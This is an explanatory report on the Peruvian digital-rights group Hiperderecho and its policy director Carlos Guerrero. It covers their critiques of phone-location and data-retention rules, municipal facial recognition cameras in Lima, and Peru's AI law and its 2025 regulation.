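# Carlos Guerrero and Hiperderecho on surveillance, data protection and AI law in Peru

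## Who Carlos Guerrero is and how he judges technology rules

Carlos Guerrero Argote is a Peruvian lawyer who has been director of public policy at Hiperderecho, a non-profit association in Lima that has worked on human rights in digital settings since 2012. His published work deals mostly with surveillance and personal data, such as when the police may locate a phone, how long companies must keep call records, and what street cameras may record. Hiperderecho has since applied the same concerns to Law 31814, Peru's July 2023 law promoting the use of artificial intelligence.

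Guerrero studied law at the National University of San Marcos and then did postgraduate studies in internet governance, which deals with who makes the internet's technical and legal rules. He has held the policy post since 2014, according to *Carlos Guerrero*, a short biography from Necessary and Proportionate, a project that measures surveillance laws against human-rights principles. Other texts make that date less certain. He signed *Stalker Law in Peru* (2015) as a lawyer and researcher, and he was still a researcher when he and Miguel Morachimo published *¿Por qué derogar el Decreto Legislativo 1182?* (2016), a report arguing for the repeal of a decree on phone data. He was director of public policy by September 2019, when he and Morachimo signed Hiperderecho's *Comentarios al Proyecto de Directiva para el Tratamiento de Datos Personales* (2019), a letter on draft rules for video surveillance.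 The latest publication found under his name, *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* (2020), dates from October 2020. It is unclear whether he has since left the post or what he has done since then.

Guerrero did not run Hiperderecho. Morachimo was already its director when he wrote *State Communications Surveillance and Protection of Fundamental Rights in Peru* (2015), and he still signed as executive director in August 2020. Dilmar Villena Fernández Baca became executive director in January 2022, according to his CV, after a year as legal director.

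### Hiperderecho's work and its partners

Hiperderecho's lawyers and technology specialists read bills and draft rules that affect online rights and write to the officials in charge of them. They also request documents from public bodies and file complaints with regulators. In July 2023, for example, Hiperderecho complained to the data protection authority about the city of Lima's cameras (Hiperderecho, 2023).

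For the research report *¿Quién defiende tus datos?* ("Who defends your data?"), Guerrero Argote graded four internet providers, Telefónica, Claro, Entel and Bitel, on seven measures of how they treat their customers' privacy. He used what an ordinary customer could find on the companies' websites and social media, then sent each company a draft and invited corrections. Two companies passed, whereas most had failed in earlier editions. They were also the only two that replied, which Guerrero acknowledged may have helped their grades. Both argued that telling customers about an interception was illegal and also impossible in practice. He thought the legal argument was debatable but agreed to take the practical one into account in the next edition.

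The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an international non-profit that has defended free expression and privacy online since 1990, supplied the method for that study and paid for the 2020 edition. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, filed information requests jointly with Hiperderecho and announced them in its post *Cámaras con reconocimiento facial en Lima* (2019). Derechos Digitales does research and advocacy across Latin America and has staff from more than ten countries, according to its *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. Al Sur is a network of digital-rights groups in the region. *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, by Venturini and Garay, reports the network's survey of facial recognition, for which Villena and colleagues in other countries collected the data.

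### Three questions for a rule

In 2018 Guerrero gave a talk at ComexPerú, a foreign trade business association, on regulating technology. He proposed asking three questions about any rule: whether regulation is the best way to achieve the intended result, whether the rule is proportionate to that result, and whether its benefits outweigh its effects on human rights.

His example was the civilian drone. By his dates, inventors produced it in 2001 and regulators wrote the first rules for it in 2015, so people flew drones for fourteen years without any rules made for them. That gap could mean either that governments act too slowly or that a new device can do without its own law for a good while.

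The questions become useful once somebody names the intended result. If the aim is to keep drones away from aircraft, a rule about height and distance from airports is an obvious means, since no general law on property or privacy would achieve it. The rule is proportionate if it doesn't restrict a toy flown in a back garden. If the aim is to stop people filming their neighbours, a special drone law looks harder to justify, because data protection law already covers images of identifiable people, whatever device took them. A ban on filming from the air would also stop a journalist from recording a protest, which counts against it under the third question. Guerrero and Morachimo returned to drones in their 2019 letter, asking the authority to address them in a separate document that also covered helicopters and balloons, which would make it a rule about watching from above rather than about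 one device.

The test resembles the one constitutional courts use to assess whether a measure is suitable, necessary and proportionate, but Guerrero's version is looser. It does not specify who must answer the questions or with what evidence. With a new technology this often decides the outcome, because nobody yet has figures on harm or benefit. Most early rules will fail if their supporters bear the burden of proof and pass if their opponents do. The test also does not specify whether a large enough benefit can justify any intrusion, or whether some rights have a core that no benefit can outweigh.

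A further difficulty, which the drone example obscures, is that a rule can either restrict a technology or give the state a new use for one. The test protects inventors and users from hasty law in the first case, and citizens from the police in the second. Guerrero's writing on surveillance is almost entirely about the second kind of rule, and there he has no doubt that the state must prove its case.

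### What Law 29733 protects

When the argument over phone tracking began, Peru already had a general statute on personal data, the Personal Data Protection Law of 2011 (Law 29733). It covers any information that identifies a person or makes that person identifiable by reasonable means, whether a company or a public body holds it. Sensitive data, including biometric data (measurements of body or behaviour that can identify someone), get stronger protection. Anyone who collects personal data must first tell people what the data are for, who will receive them, how long they will be kept and what happens if someone refuses. The data protection authority, an office in the Ministry of Justice, enforces the law and can fine those who break it. But *The State of Communication and Privacy Law in Peru (2020)*, a country report from Necessary and Proportionate, notes that the law exempts databases that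 public bodies run when they need the data to exercise their powers, and for reasons of national defence or public safety. This leaves a gap in the law's coverage of the police, which probably helps to explain why the dispute over phone data centred on the Constitution instead.

### Legislative Decree 1182

The executive issued Legislative Decree 1182 on 27 July 2015, the day before the independence holiday, using lawmaking powers granted by Congress. Critics soon called it the Ley Stalker.

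One is to let the police obtain the live location of a phone without asking a judge first. The crime must be flagrant, meaning in progress or only just committed, and carry more than four years in prison, and the investigation must need the location. A specialised police unit checks the request and sends it to the operator. The operator must answer immediately, at any hour of any day, according to the English text of article 4 published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A judge then reviews the measure within 72 hours and can uphold or annul it. A judge who upholds it sets a period of up to sixty days. This can be extended any number of times, according to the Global Network Initiative, whose legal overview draws on Hiperderecho.

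The decree also requires operators to keep the "data derived from telecommunications" of all their customers for three years. For the first twelve months, operators must store the records in a system that allows real-time consultation; for the next twenty-four, they have seven days to hand them over. The police need a judge's authorisation to obtain these records, a safeguard Guerrero left out in 2015 when he wrote that the records could "be checked at any time". The decree does not define "data derived from telecommunications", but Guerrero and Morachimo took it to cover the length of calls, the participants, the device, its location, and the volume and type of internet traffic.

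Prosecutors could already obtain a phone's location under article 230 of the Criminal Procedure Code, but only through a judge. The government defended the live-tracking decree by arguing that this process took too long to catch criminals in the act, especially extortionists. It also maintained that location is not part of a communication, so the constitutional secrecy of communications does not protect it.

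Some people outside the government agreed. Guerrero and Morachimo recorded their views five years later in Hiperderecho's *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 05091/2020-CR* (2020), a letter to Congress. Roberto Pereira of the Instituto de Prensa y Sociedad, a press-freedom organisation, conceded that the decree intruded on privacy but thought it legitimate because it applied only to flagrant crime. Peru's ombudsman accepted it within similar limits. José Álvaro Quiroga, a former head of the data protection authority, thought it senseless to use the right to privacy to protect criminals' data.

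This argument is serious because an hour matters in a kidnapping, and a person's location at that moment reveals less than a recorded conversation. But the need for speed supports having a judge on call at night about as well as it supports acting without a judge's prior approval.

Hiperderecho's main objection to the decree is constitutional. Article 2 of Peru's Constitution allows the authorities to intercept communications only on a judge's reasoned order. The same article lets the police enter a home or arrest a person without an order when the crime is flagrant, but it makes no such exception for communications. Guerrero and Morachimo concluded that an ordinary decree cannot add one. They argued that even if the Constitution's drafters could not have foreseen phone tracking, they knew about landline tapping and still left the exception out. They also took the decree's requirement that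 the police go to a judge afterwards as a sign that location is protected, because otherwise a judge would not need to review it.

The two authors argued that secrecy extends to location, but the Constitutional Tribunal passages they relied on concern the identity of the speakers, the origin and destination of calls, and their time and duration. None mentions the position of a phone, and two come from the opinions of individual judges. Extending the secrecy of call records to location is reasonable, since a week of positions reveals where a person sleeps and whom they visit, but Guerrero went too far in 2015 when he wrote that the court had already decided the point.

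Both texts predate the ComexPerú talk, but their other arguments fit its questions well, including whether the decree was the best means. Guerrero and Morachimo noted that a criminal can use a public phone, call over the internet or throw the handset away, and that a location is little help in a crowded market or a tall building. They also pointed to a 2014 census in which almost 40 per cent of police stations lacked adequate and permanent water, drainage and electricity, and only 38.5 per cent had an adequate internet connection of their own. These facts show that the police had other needs, but not that tracking is useless, because plenty of criminals are careless with their phones.

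The proportionality objection to storing everyone's records is stronger than the one to live tracking. The three conditions at least tie tracking to a particular crime, whereas operators must store records on every customer, suspect or not. EFF described this as a shift from individual suspicion to mass collection. Guerrero and Morachimo compared the decree with the European Union's data retention directive, which the EU's court had struck down, and with a Paraguayan bill for twelve months' storage, which the legislature there had shelved. Neither precedent binds Peru, a point they made about the European one.

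The government offered almost no evidence of the decree's benefits. Its explanatory memorandum argued that criminals were using mobile phones, that such crimes were rising sharply and that existing law hampered the police, but its tables counted crimes in general, without separating those that involved a phone. Guerrero Argote complained that the state had not said how many crimes the decree would prevent, and summed up its attitude as "we are convinced that we need it". He put the burden of proof on the government, which seems right for a measure that affects every phone user in the country. But he gave no figures for his own claim that similar laws elsewhere had brought no meaningful fall in crime.

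The critics wanted different remedies. In a letter published by the Australian Privacy Foundation (2015), a coalition asked Congress to reject the decree entirely. Guerrero and Morachimo wanted to repeal two parts of it, location access without a judge and the three-year data storage. In a flyer from the same campaign, Hiperderecho (2016) also asked for rules on keeping and destroying the data and for regular statistics on how often and how successfully the police used the power.

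The police never provided those statistics. The available figures come from Telefónica's transparency report, which Guerrero and Morachimo used in their 2020 letter. The company granted 9,595 police requests for location in 2015, 33,115 in 2016, 44,359 in 2017 and 103,069 in 2018, when it recorded only 12 refusals. The tenfold rise makes the critics' case look slightly stronger than it is, because the decree was in force for only five months of 2015; from 2016 to 2018 the number tripled. But Telefónica had under a third of Peru's mobile lines in early 2020, so the national total must have been larger. Nobody outside the state can tell how many of the requests led to an arrest or survived a judge's review.

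The letter was a response to a bill that would have widened the decree. The bill would have let the police track phones in preliminary investigations of crimes against life, liberty or property, even when the crime was not flagrant. Guerrero and Morachimo quoted the decree's own defenders against it. Pereira had accepted the decree because it was confined to flagrant crime, and the executive had told the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that ignoring any of the three conditions would make the power illegitimate. Guerrero and Morachimo argued that an exception covering most of the criminal code would become the usual procedure, and that the police would then have little reason to go through a prosecutor and a judge. The bill also gave operators 24 hours to respond. The Global Network Initiative's later overview lists the same deadline as law, which suggests that at least this part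 of the bill passed.

The two men could not check whether the old deadline had caused problems, because the government classified the protocol between the police and the operators. The interior minister had announced the protocol in October 2015. After the organisation Justicia y Transparencia sued, a judge ordered the ministry to publish it in 2017, and the ministry appealed to the Constitutional Tribunal. Hiperderecho's *Vigilados en secreto* (2025) still listed the protocol among its cases of state opacity.

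## Video surveillance and facial recognition in Lima

On 5 September 2019, Guerrero and Morachimo wrote to the data protection authority on behalf of Hiperderecho about its draft directive on video surveillance, which would set out how Law 29733 applies to anyone who runs cameras. They asked for a table showing which cameras are proportionate to which purpose, a storage limit of 30 days instead of 60, separate rules for drones, and strict limits on facial recognition.

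They expected the number of cameras to grow exponentially, because several laws already required people to install them. According to *«Brace yourselves! La videovigilancia ya viene»* (Murillo Chávez, 2019), two statutes form the general framework for video surveillance in Peru. Law 30120 deals with footage of suspected crimes from cameras on the outside of buildings. Legislative Decree 1218 covers cameras in public places, on public transport, and in businesses with room for fifty people or more. When Guerrero and Morachimo wrote their letter, the interior ministry had drafted a joint regulation for the two statutes, but the government had not yet approved it.

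### Which cameras, and how long to keep the footage

The justice ministry's draft directive required video surveillance to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for its purpose, but it didn't explain how a shopkeeper or a mayor could tell which cameras would be excessive. The interior ministry's draft set minimum standards, including high-definition images sharp enough to identify faces and, in public places and shopping centres, dome cameras that rotate 360 degrees and zoom in. Buses could have fixed cameras with lower resolution, but these needed night vision and microphones. Someone who bought the equipment the interior ministry required might therefore break the justice ministry's rule on proportionality.

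Guerrero and Morachimo proposed a reference table, even if only as guidance. It would describe cameras by size, functions, level of detail and technology, and show which were acceptable for security, schools and workplaces. They wanted a similar table for drones.

A table would help a small business that cannot afford a lawyer. But whether a camera is excessive also depends on where it points, who watches the screen and what software it uses. The same dome camera is more intrusive opposite a clinic than above a crossroads, and an operator can add facial recognition to an ordinary high-definition camera years after buying it.

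The draft directive let operators keep footage for up to sixty days unless sector rules differed. Guerrero and Morachimo saw no justification for sixty days and proposed thirty, the limit the draft set for schools. They argued that camera operators already had to report possible crimes at once, and that an employer who supervises staff properly will notice misconduct within a month. If an incident comes to light, the law already lets the operator keep the recording longer. Their argument leaves out the people in the footage, who may need it themselves and may not ask for it within a month.

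Guerrero and Morachimo also objected to the cost of storing footage for longer. At an assumed 4 megabits per second, a camera records 43.2 gigabytes a day, so a shop with eight cameras would need roughly 21 terabytes of storage for 60 days of footage, compared with 10 for 30 days. Some small businesses had to install cameras to get a licence, and the two men feared that the longer period would amount to an unlawful bureaucratic barrier. Their objection would apply if the draft had required businesses to keep footage for a minimum period, but it set a maximum, so a shopkeeper could have saved money by deleting everything after a week.

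### What the government adopted

The authority approved the final directive on 10 January 2020. The official gazette, El Peruano, printed the approval, *Resolución 02-2020-JUS/DGTAIPD* (2020), and referred readers to the justice ministry's website for the directive and the replies to the public consultation. The approval does not show whether the authority accepted the table, the 30-day limit or the request on drones.

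According to Hiperderecho's *Denuncia*, the July 2023 complaint about Lima's cameras, the authority had replied that facial recognition requires a person's express written consent unless a legal provision says otherwise. This exception looks wider than the one in Law 29733, which allows sensitive data to be processed without consent only if a law authorises it for important reasons of public interest. A ministry can issue a "legal provision" without going through Congress.

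The interior ministry's regulation followed in April 2020 (El Peruano, 2020) and moved away from what Guerrero and Morachimo wanted. They had cited the ministry's draft in their favour because it required operators to destroy footage after thirty days unless the authorities had requested it. The final text instead requires operators to keep footage for at least 45 days, unless sector rules differ, but exempts cameras on the outside of private buildings. For everyone else, the cost objection, which was weak against the draft directive, now has some force, because 45 days of footage from the camera in the example fills about 1.9 terabytes.

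The ministry dropped the exact resolution from its standards for public places. Cameras there must produce images clear enough to show people and number plates, transmit them in real time and be able to connect to a national surveillance centre. The standards do not mention facial recognition. The regulation confirms that Law 29733 applies, so operators must tell the public about the cameras and register the system with the data protection authority. They must also give the police or prosecutors any footage of a suspected crime within 24 hours of learning about it.

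### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition can identify the people a camera records. Guerrero and Morachimo warned in 2019 that this would allow operators to build databases of people's movements, the places they often visit and who attends protests. They wanted municipalities and the police to consider the technology's effectiveness, necessity and proportionality, along with protocols for protecting the data, before using it, but they did not ask for a ban. These recommendations are close to the three questions Guerrero had proposed at ComexPerú.

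The 2023 complaint by Hiperderecho divides the process into three steps:

- **Enrolment.** The operator collects images of known people, extracts biometric data from each face and links the data to a name. Hiperderecho's concern here is that people may end up on the list without their consent or a law that allows it.
- **Storage.** The operator keeps these records in a database. If someone steals or alters them, the damage is hard to repair, because a person can change a password but not a face.
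- **Comparison.** A camera films passers-by, and the software extracts the same kind of data from their faces and checks them against the database in real time. Hiperderecho considers this mass surveillance that undermines the presumption of innocence, since the system checks everyone in the street as a possible criminal.

Mistakes happen when people are added to facial recognition databases. Venturini and Garay report that civil society groups found data on minors in the database Buenos Aires used to look for fugitives.

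Facial recognition software has to process a face before it can tell whether the person is on the list, so on a street it handles the biometric data of everyone who passes. Because nobody can collect written consent from a crowd, the legal question in practice is whether a law authorises the system.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when few of the people in a crowd are wanted. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a city's cameras in a day, 20 of them are on the wanted list, and the software recognises nine in ten of those 20 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would raise 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly 85 per cent of the people it flagged would not be wanted. The harm depends on how officers respond. An officer who compares the two photographs before stopping anyone will catch many of the errors, but one who trusts the alarm will stop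 many innocent people. Better software would reduce the errors, but it would not address Hiperderecho's objection to checking everyone.

Like other Latin American countries, Peru installed such systems before making rules for them. In their survey for Al Sur in April and May 2021, Venturini and Garay counted 38 public facial recognition systems in nine Latin American countries, 22 of them active. Officials could point to a legal basis for only 14, usually a rule about something else, such as ordinary cameras, that they interpreted broadly to cover facial recognition. Only the Buenos Aires system had anything resembling a study of its effects on human rights, and that consisted of the city's own statement that it had run tests to reduce errors.

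The survey lists one Peruvian system, in Gamarra, a large commercial area in the Lima district of La Victoria. Desarrollos Terrestres agreed to install cameras and provide a monitoring system, and in return the municipality would make it easier for the company to lay telecommunications networks in the district. The company made similar agreements with other districts. Such an agreement costs a municipality little up front, so nobody has to justify the cameras in the budget.

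### La Victoria

In November 2019, Access Now announced its information requests with Hiperderecho and reported that three Lima districts had started to install facial recognition cameras without consulting residents. A formal complaint followed in La Victoria, but sources disagree about when. powerlaw.africa's *Peru*, a short summary of the case, dates the complaint to 2019 and attributes it to the two organisations. The official file, summarised in the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos' *Resolución Directoral N.º 103-2024-JUS/DGTAIPD* (2024), dates it to 16 October 2020 and refers to a single male complainant, whose name the ministry removed. The file is the better authority on the date, and 2019 may be the year of the information requests.

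The authority wrote to the municipality in February 2021 to ask how many cameras it had, what software ran them and whether they recognised faces. It inspected the system remotely on 16 April. Two weeks later its analyst concluded that the municipality was not processing personal data through facial recognition but lacked written procedures for deciding who could use the system and what each user could do.

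According to powerlaw.africa, the authority found that the facial recognition software was not in use at the time of the inspection, which leaves open whether the municipality had it. The sanction names the video system as AnyVision, which is also the name of a company that developed facial recognition software, but the municipality's appeal refers to another platform, EZStation. Ten days after the inspection, the municipality approved a protocol for its camera operators. The protocol's stated purpose was to regulate the district's existing "video surveillance and facial recognition" cameras. None of this proves that the municipality ever identified anyone by their face, but the inspection could not rule out earlier use, because it was done remotely and the municipality knew the date in advance.

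On 14 July 2022 the authority fined La Victoria 1.84 tax units, the reference amount Peru uses for taxes and fines, for a minor breach of the security rules. It also ordered the municipality to document how it assigned and reviewed users' permissions.

The municipality appealed. It argued that only staff of its monitoring centre could see the footage, that each had a username and password, and that it released recordings only to the police or prosecutors on written request. It also said the footage helped it follow patterns of crime in the district, plan joint patrols with the police, and find and arrest gangs.

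On 2 December 2024 the Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos rejected the appeal and upheld the fine. It accepted that the municipality had by then documented how users got access, which had already reduced the basic fine by 15 per cent, but found no documentation of permissions or regular reviews. The arguments about crime did not change the outcome, because the charge concerned how the system was managed, not its purpose. The decision came almost 28 months after the appeal, although the administrative procedure law sets a limit of thirty days.

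The case began with facial recognition but ended in a small fine over paperwork. The missing procedures matter because without them an employee can more easily look up a neighbour or a former partner. But the authority never had to decide whether a district may scan faces in the street. Its decision also didn't address the storage period, although La Victoria had told the authority that it kept footage for 31 days. That period is close to what Guerrero and Morachimo had proposed, but it appears to fall short of the 45-day minimum in the interior ministry's regulation.

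### Metropolitan Lima

On 23 June 2023, Rafael López Aliaga, the mayor of Lima, posted a TikTok video showing street cameras with facial recognition. According to press reports, the city had connected its cameras to an AI system that would recognise the criminals most wanted by the police. The law firm Iriarte & Asociados asked the city for the system's security protocols, software audits, contracts, legal opinions and registration. According to the firm, the city had none of these, only an "agreement of intent" between the mayor and the internet provider Claro.

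Hiperderecho filed its complaint, which concerns nine cameras, on 4 July. Villena signed it, and Guerrero's name does not appear on it. Hiperderecho accused the city of breaking Law 29733 by filming people without their consent and without a law that made consent unnecessary. It also said the city had announced the cameras in the media but had no document defining their purpose, and had not told the public how long it would keep the data or who would receive them. According to the complaint, the city had no security protocol, no procedure for deleting images and no clear channel through which people could request their data. Hiperderecho also searched the authority's register and found no entry for the database of faces, and nobody outside the city government knew where the faces came from.

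The complaint could rely on a view the authority had already published. In a September 2022 press release to election candidates, the authority said that municipalities may run cameras for public safety but may not decide on their own to identify people by biometric data. Only the police and prosecutors may do that, case by case, because they have privileged access to the national identity register. The authority later said that eleven of its advisory opinions supported this position.

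If the authority is right, the city had no power to run the system, however good its protocols were. But this view gives people much less protection against the police, who could take over the cameras and the list of wanted people. The words "case by case" may still restrict the police, since a system that checks every passer-by does not operate case by case.

The complaint's weak point is its evidence that the cameras actually identified people. Hiperderecho relied on the mayor's video, press reports and the law firm's account of the city's reply. The missing documents could mean that the city was running an unlawful system, or that it had demonstrated a system not yet in regular use. The difference matters because in La Victoria, once the inspectors decided that facial recognition was not running, the case was limited to access rules. The complaint asked the authority only to admit and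 process the case, not to suspend the cameras in the meantime. It is unclear what the authority decided.

In a separate request on 24 July 2023, a member of the public asked the city how many of its cameras used facial recognition, with what software and in which districts. The city did not reply, and it sent no defence when he appealed. On 5 September the Tribunal de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información Pública, in *Resolución N° 003090-2023-JUS/TTAIP-Segunda Sala* (2023), ordered the city to hand over the information or state clearly that none existed, and gave it seven working days to prove that it had complied. It is also unclear whether the city did so.

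### Do the cameras help to identify criminals?

Both municipalities defended their cameras as a way of catching criminals. The aim is reasonable, because a wanted person can walk past officers who have never seen his photograph. But neither municipality seems to have published arrest figures, and the best available numbers come from the police.

Between 2017 and 2019 the facial identification section of the police received 776 requests to identify people filmed by municipal cameras in Lima. It resolved 28, or 3.6 per cent, according to the *Guía de estandarización con especificaciones técnicas de las cámaras de video vigilancia*, a study from the Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú. The study attributes the low rate to badly placed cameras, poor image quality and poor staff management.

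These figures show that police experts could rarely identify people by their faces in the footage. They do not measure live facial recognition, because the experts worked from recordings after the event, and they give no information about false alarms. They also exclude cases that the police solved using footage in other ways, such as from a number plate or a jacket that a witness recognised.

A mayor might take the result to mean that the city needs sharper cameras in better places, while Hiperderecho could see it as a sign that municipalities were adding cameras without getting much from the ones they had. The study proposes a guide to standardise the cameras. Sharper images would probably help the experts, but they would also make it easier to run facial recognition on everyone else. Guerrero and Morachimo had wanted the authority's table to address this conflict.

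It is unclear how many cameras in Lima recognise faces in 2026. The interior ministry's regulation provides for a public register of cameras, but entries only have to include the brand, the location, the owner and whether the camera is analogue or digital, so even a complete register might not show which cameras identify people. Peru's Congress still cites the interior ministry's regulation in a directive, from 2024 or later, on its own cameras. Since January 2026, the AI regulation has added limits on biometric identification to those in Law 29733.

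## Peru's AI law and what Hiperderecho asked of its regulation

Law 31814 promotes AI and does very little to restrain it. Congress passed it in June 2023, and El Peruano published the official text, *Ley 31814* (2023), on 5 July. The law has five short articles, and its stated aim is to encourage the use of AI for economic and social development while giving priority to people and human rights. It defines AI in promotional terms, as a technology with the potential to improve people's welfare.

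The law opens with six principles: a risk-based approach, wide participation in debates on AI policy, shared governance of the internet, a digital society that values information and new technology, ethical development, and privacy. The last comes closest to a rule because it forbids AI to infringe people's privacy, but the law sets no penalty for violating it.

The law names one authority, the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation in the prime minister's office, to both promote and supervise AI. It left the details to a regulation, which the executive had to approve within 90 working days, by about November 2023.

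The executive took almost two years longer. It published a first draft on 2 May 2024, according to *Informe Nro 00102 DPRC 2024* (2024), a report from the telecommunications regulator Osiptel. A second draft followed on 19 November, as the newsletter ailegaltech noted in *Nuevo proyecto de reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*. The prime minister's office, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, published the final AI regulation, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), on 9 September 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

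### The comments of May 2024

The law firm PRCP reported in *Se publica proyecto de reglamento de la ley que promueve el uso* (2024) that the public had until 1 June 2024 to comment on the first draft. Access Now and Hiperderecho submitted their *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024) on 31 May. Franco Giandana Gigena signed for Access Now and Rubiela Gaspar Clavo for Hiperderecho. Guerrero did not sign, so the comments are evidence of Hiperderecho's view and not of his.

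Access Now and Hiperderecho's first concern was who would have to comply. The draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*, applied to the private sector only "where applicable". They wanted it to name private companies, because a company's system can damage people's rights as badly as a ministry's. The wording was vague, and Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian academic, later described the draft as limited to the public sector, according to *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026), a policy report from Colombia's Universidad de los Andes. The draft's second article does cover the private sector, though weakly.

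The draft also placed nearly all its duties on the deployer (*implementador*), which it defined as anyone who uses an AI system for more than personal activities. This would include a shop assistant who drafts a notice with a chatbot and a hospital that buys diagnostic software. The hospital would have to ensure the quality of training data it has never seen. Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for separate definitions and duties for developers, deployers, importers and distributors.

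Hiperderecho wanted deadlines for adapting systems already in use, and lighter duties for small firms. For both, it pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which allowed six months before its bans applied and two years before its rules on high-risk systems did. The Act also offers small firms lower fees and priority access to supervised testing.

Access Now and Hiperderecho also asked for a human rights impact assessment before anyone puts a system into use. The draft mentioned only "ethical impact", without defining it. They distrusted the term, noting that one inventory lists more than 170 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. An official can pick whichever set suits, whereas human rights are already binding law. This is a good reason to prefer a rights assessment, although an assessor who works for the organisation buying the system can write a favourable assessment of either kind.

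Access Now and Hiperderecho liked one measure in the draft, which would require public bodies to send the Secretariat a list of their AI systems every three months, for publication online. The list would give each system's type, its purpose and the person responsible for it. The two groups wanted to turn it into a free, machine-readable public register that also described the tasks given to each system, its training data and its security measures.

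Their most far-reaching demand was to ban automated recognition of human features in public spaces for any purpose. The ban would cover faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and any other biometric, physiological or behavioural signal. They argued that such systems violate the presumption of innocence and discourage people from taking part in public life, and that this harm is out of proportion to any aim.

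The proposed wording is broader than the argument for it. The two organisations' explanation refers to real-time recognition, but their draft article is not limited to it, so it would also stop the police from running recognition software on a recording of a street murder. It might even cover a fingerprint reader that a person chooses to use at a public counter. The presumption of innocence is a strong argument against scanning a whole crowd, but a weak one against these two uses.

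### Risk or rights

Access Now and Hiperderecho also suggested abandoning the risk-based approach and building the regulation on human rights. They argued that a government that starts from risk makes rights negotiable, because it treats them as something to balance against values such as innovation. They also objected to the conditions that risk-based laws attach to their bans, such as requiring that harm be likely or exempting national security and migration control. In their view, these conditions show people how to avoid the law.

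The draft's rule on social scoring, for example, banned rating people's trustworthiness by their social behaviour only if the rating harmed them and was also disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to its context. Someone with a bad score would have to prove both, perhaps without knowing that the score existed. Access Now and Hiperderecho proposed making the scoring itself unlawful.

The case for grading duties by risk is that most AI is not dangerous. A spelling checker should not carry the same duties as a system that decides who receives a food subsidy, and an authority with few staff has to choose which systems to examine. Access Now and Hiperderecho used this reasoning when they asked for the rule on human supervision to refer to high-risk systems. They also argued for including companies because a system's risk does not depend on who owns it.

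A regulation based on rights would still require balancing. Most rights have limits, and courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate, much as Guerrero did in his three questions. The regulation would have to settle, for example, whether the police may scan a station for a kidnapped child. But it can prohibit a few uses outright. The objection to the draft is strong on this point, because a broad exception decides many future cases before anyone has looked at their facts.

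A law can ban some uses of AI outright and grade the rest by risk. Gutiérrez and Hurtado describe nine approaches to regulating AI, including those based on risks and on rights, and point out that laws often combine several. Access Now and Hiperderecho did not explain how a regulation without risk classes would work, and they proposed their own ban as an entry in the draft's list of unacceptable risks. The government also had a legal reason to refuse, because a risk-based approach is the first principle of Law 31814 and a regulation cannot easily discard a principle of the law it implements.

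### What changed in the final text

| Demand | Draft of May 2024 | AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Include private companies clearly | Art. 2: private sector, "where applicable" | Arts. 3 and 31–33: private sector, with its own chapter of duties and good practice |
| Deadlines for existing systems | None | First Final Provision: one to four years, with no separate rule for existing systems |
| Lighter duties for small firms | None | First Final Provision: separate deadlines, same duties |
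| Human rights impact assessment | Art. 20: ethical impact, in later guidelines | Arts. 30 and 32: study of effects on fundamental rights, compulsory for public bodies, voluntary for companies |
| Separate duties for developers and deployers | Art. 3: defines only the deployer | Arts. 6 and 31: separate definitions, same duties |
| Public register | Art. 8: quarterly public list of state systems | No such list; art. 31: private developers and deployers keep records on high-risk systems |
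| Ban on recognising people in public spaces | Art. 14: high risk | Art. 23: ban on real-time identification, with exceptions |
| Rights instead of risk classes | Art. 14: four classes | Art. 22: three classes |

On most of these points, the final text is closer to the comments than the draft was, but the comments did not necessarily cause the changes. Companies, universities and public bodies also responded to the consultations, and the European law used as a model already had phased deadlines and separate roles.

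The clearest loss from the draft is its register of AI systems. Public bodies must now publish the source code of AI systems they pay for with public money. A programmer could learn more from that code than from the register, but most people would find a list of what each system does and who is responsible for it more useful.

The regulation also gives small firms less relief than it appears to. Small firms have two years to comply and microenterprises have three, apparently whatever their sector. Large companies in agriculture or mining have three years, and those in sectors the regulation does not name have four. Read literally, these deadlines require a small company that makes software for farms to comply a year before a large competitor.

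### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros sorted AI into prohibited uses, high-risk uses and everything else, which it considers acceptable. It is unlawful to use AI to:

- influence people's decisions by deception or manipulation, including subliminal techniques;
- give a machine the capacity to kill without human supervision, in civilian settings;
- carry out mass surveillance that has no legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights;
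- infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data, or rate people in ways that lead to discriminatory or disproportionate results;
- identify people by biometric data in real time in public spaces in order to categorise them, subject to exceptions;
- predict that someone will commit a crime from a profile or an assessment of their personality.

Two of these bans are stricter than in the draft, which prohibited manipulation only where considerable harm was likely and classed crime prediction as high risk without banning it. Access Now and Hiperderecho had asked for both changes. Police may still use AI to help assess whether a person was involved in a crime that has already occurred, if the system relies on verifiable facts and a human supervises it.

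High-risk uses include managing critical infrastructure, assessing schoolchildren, hiring and dismissing workers, allocating social programmes, scoring people for credit, controlling access to health care and supporting diagnosis. Inferring emotions at work or in schools is also high risk, unless it is done for medical or safety reasons. A final clause covers other threats to life, safety or fundamental rights if discrimination is likely or human supervision is very difficult. The list no longer includes software that supports judges, which was in the draft.

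Anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system must tell users beforehand what it is for and what kinds of decisions it can make. If the decisions affect human rights, the people concerned must receive a plain-language explanation of the main factors. Private developers and deployers must also keep a record of the system's data sources and logic, and in sensitive fields such as health and finance they need trained staff who can stop or overrule it.

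### The exceptions for biometric identification

The ban on real-time identification has two exceptions. One allows a biometric check whose only purpose is to confirm a person's digital identity. The other allows real-time identification in preliminary investigations of serious crimes. This second exception is very broad, covering crimes against life and health, liberty, property, sexual freedom and public administration, as well as money laundering, drug trafficking, illegal mining and organised crime.

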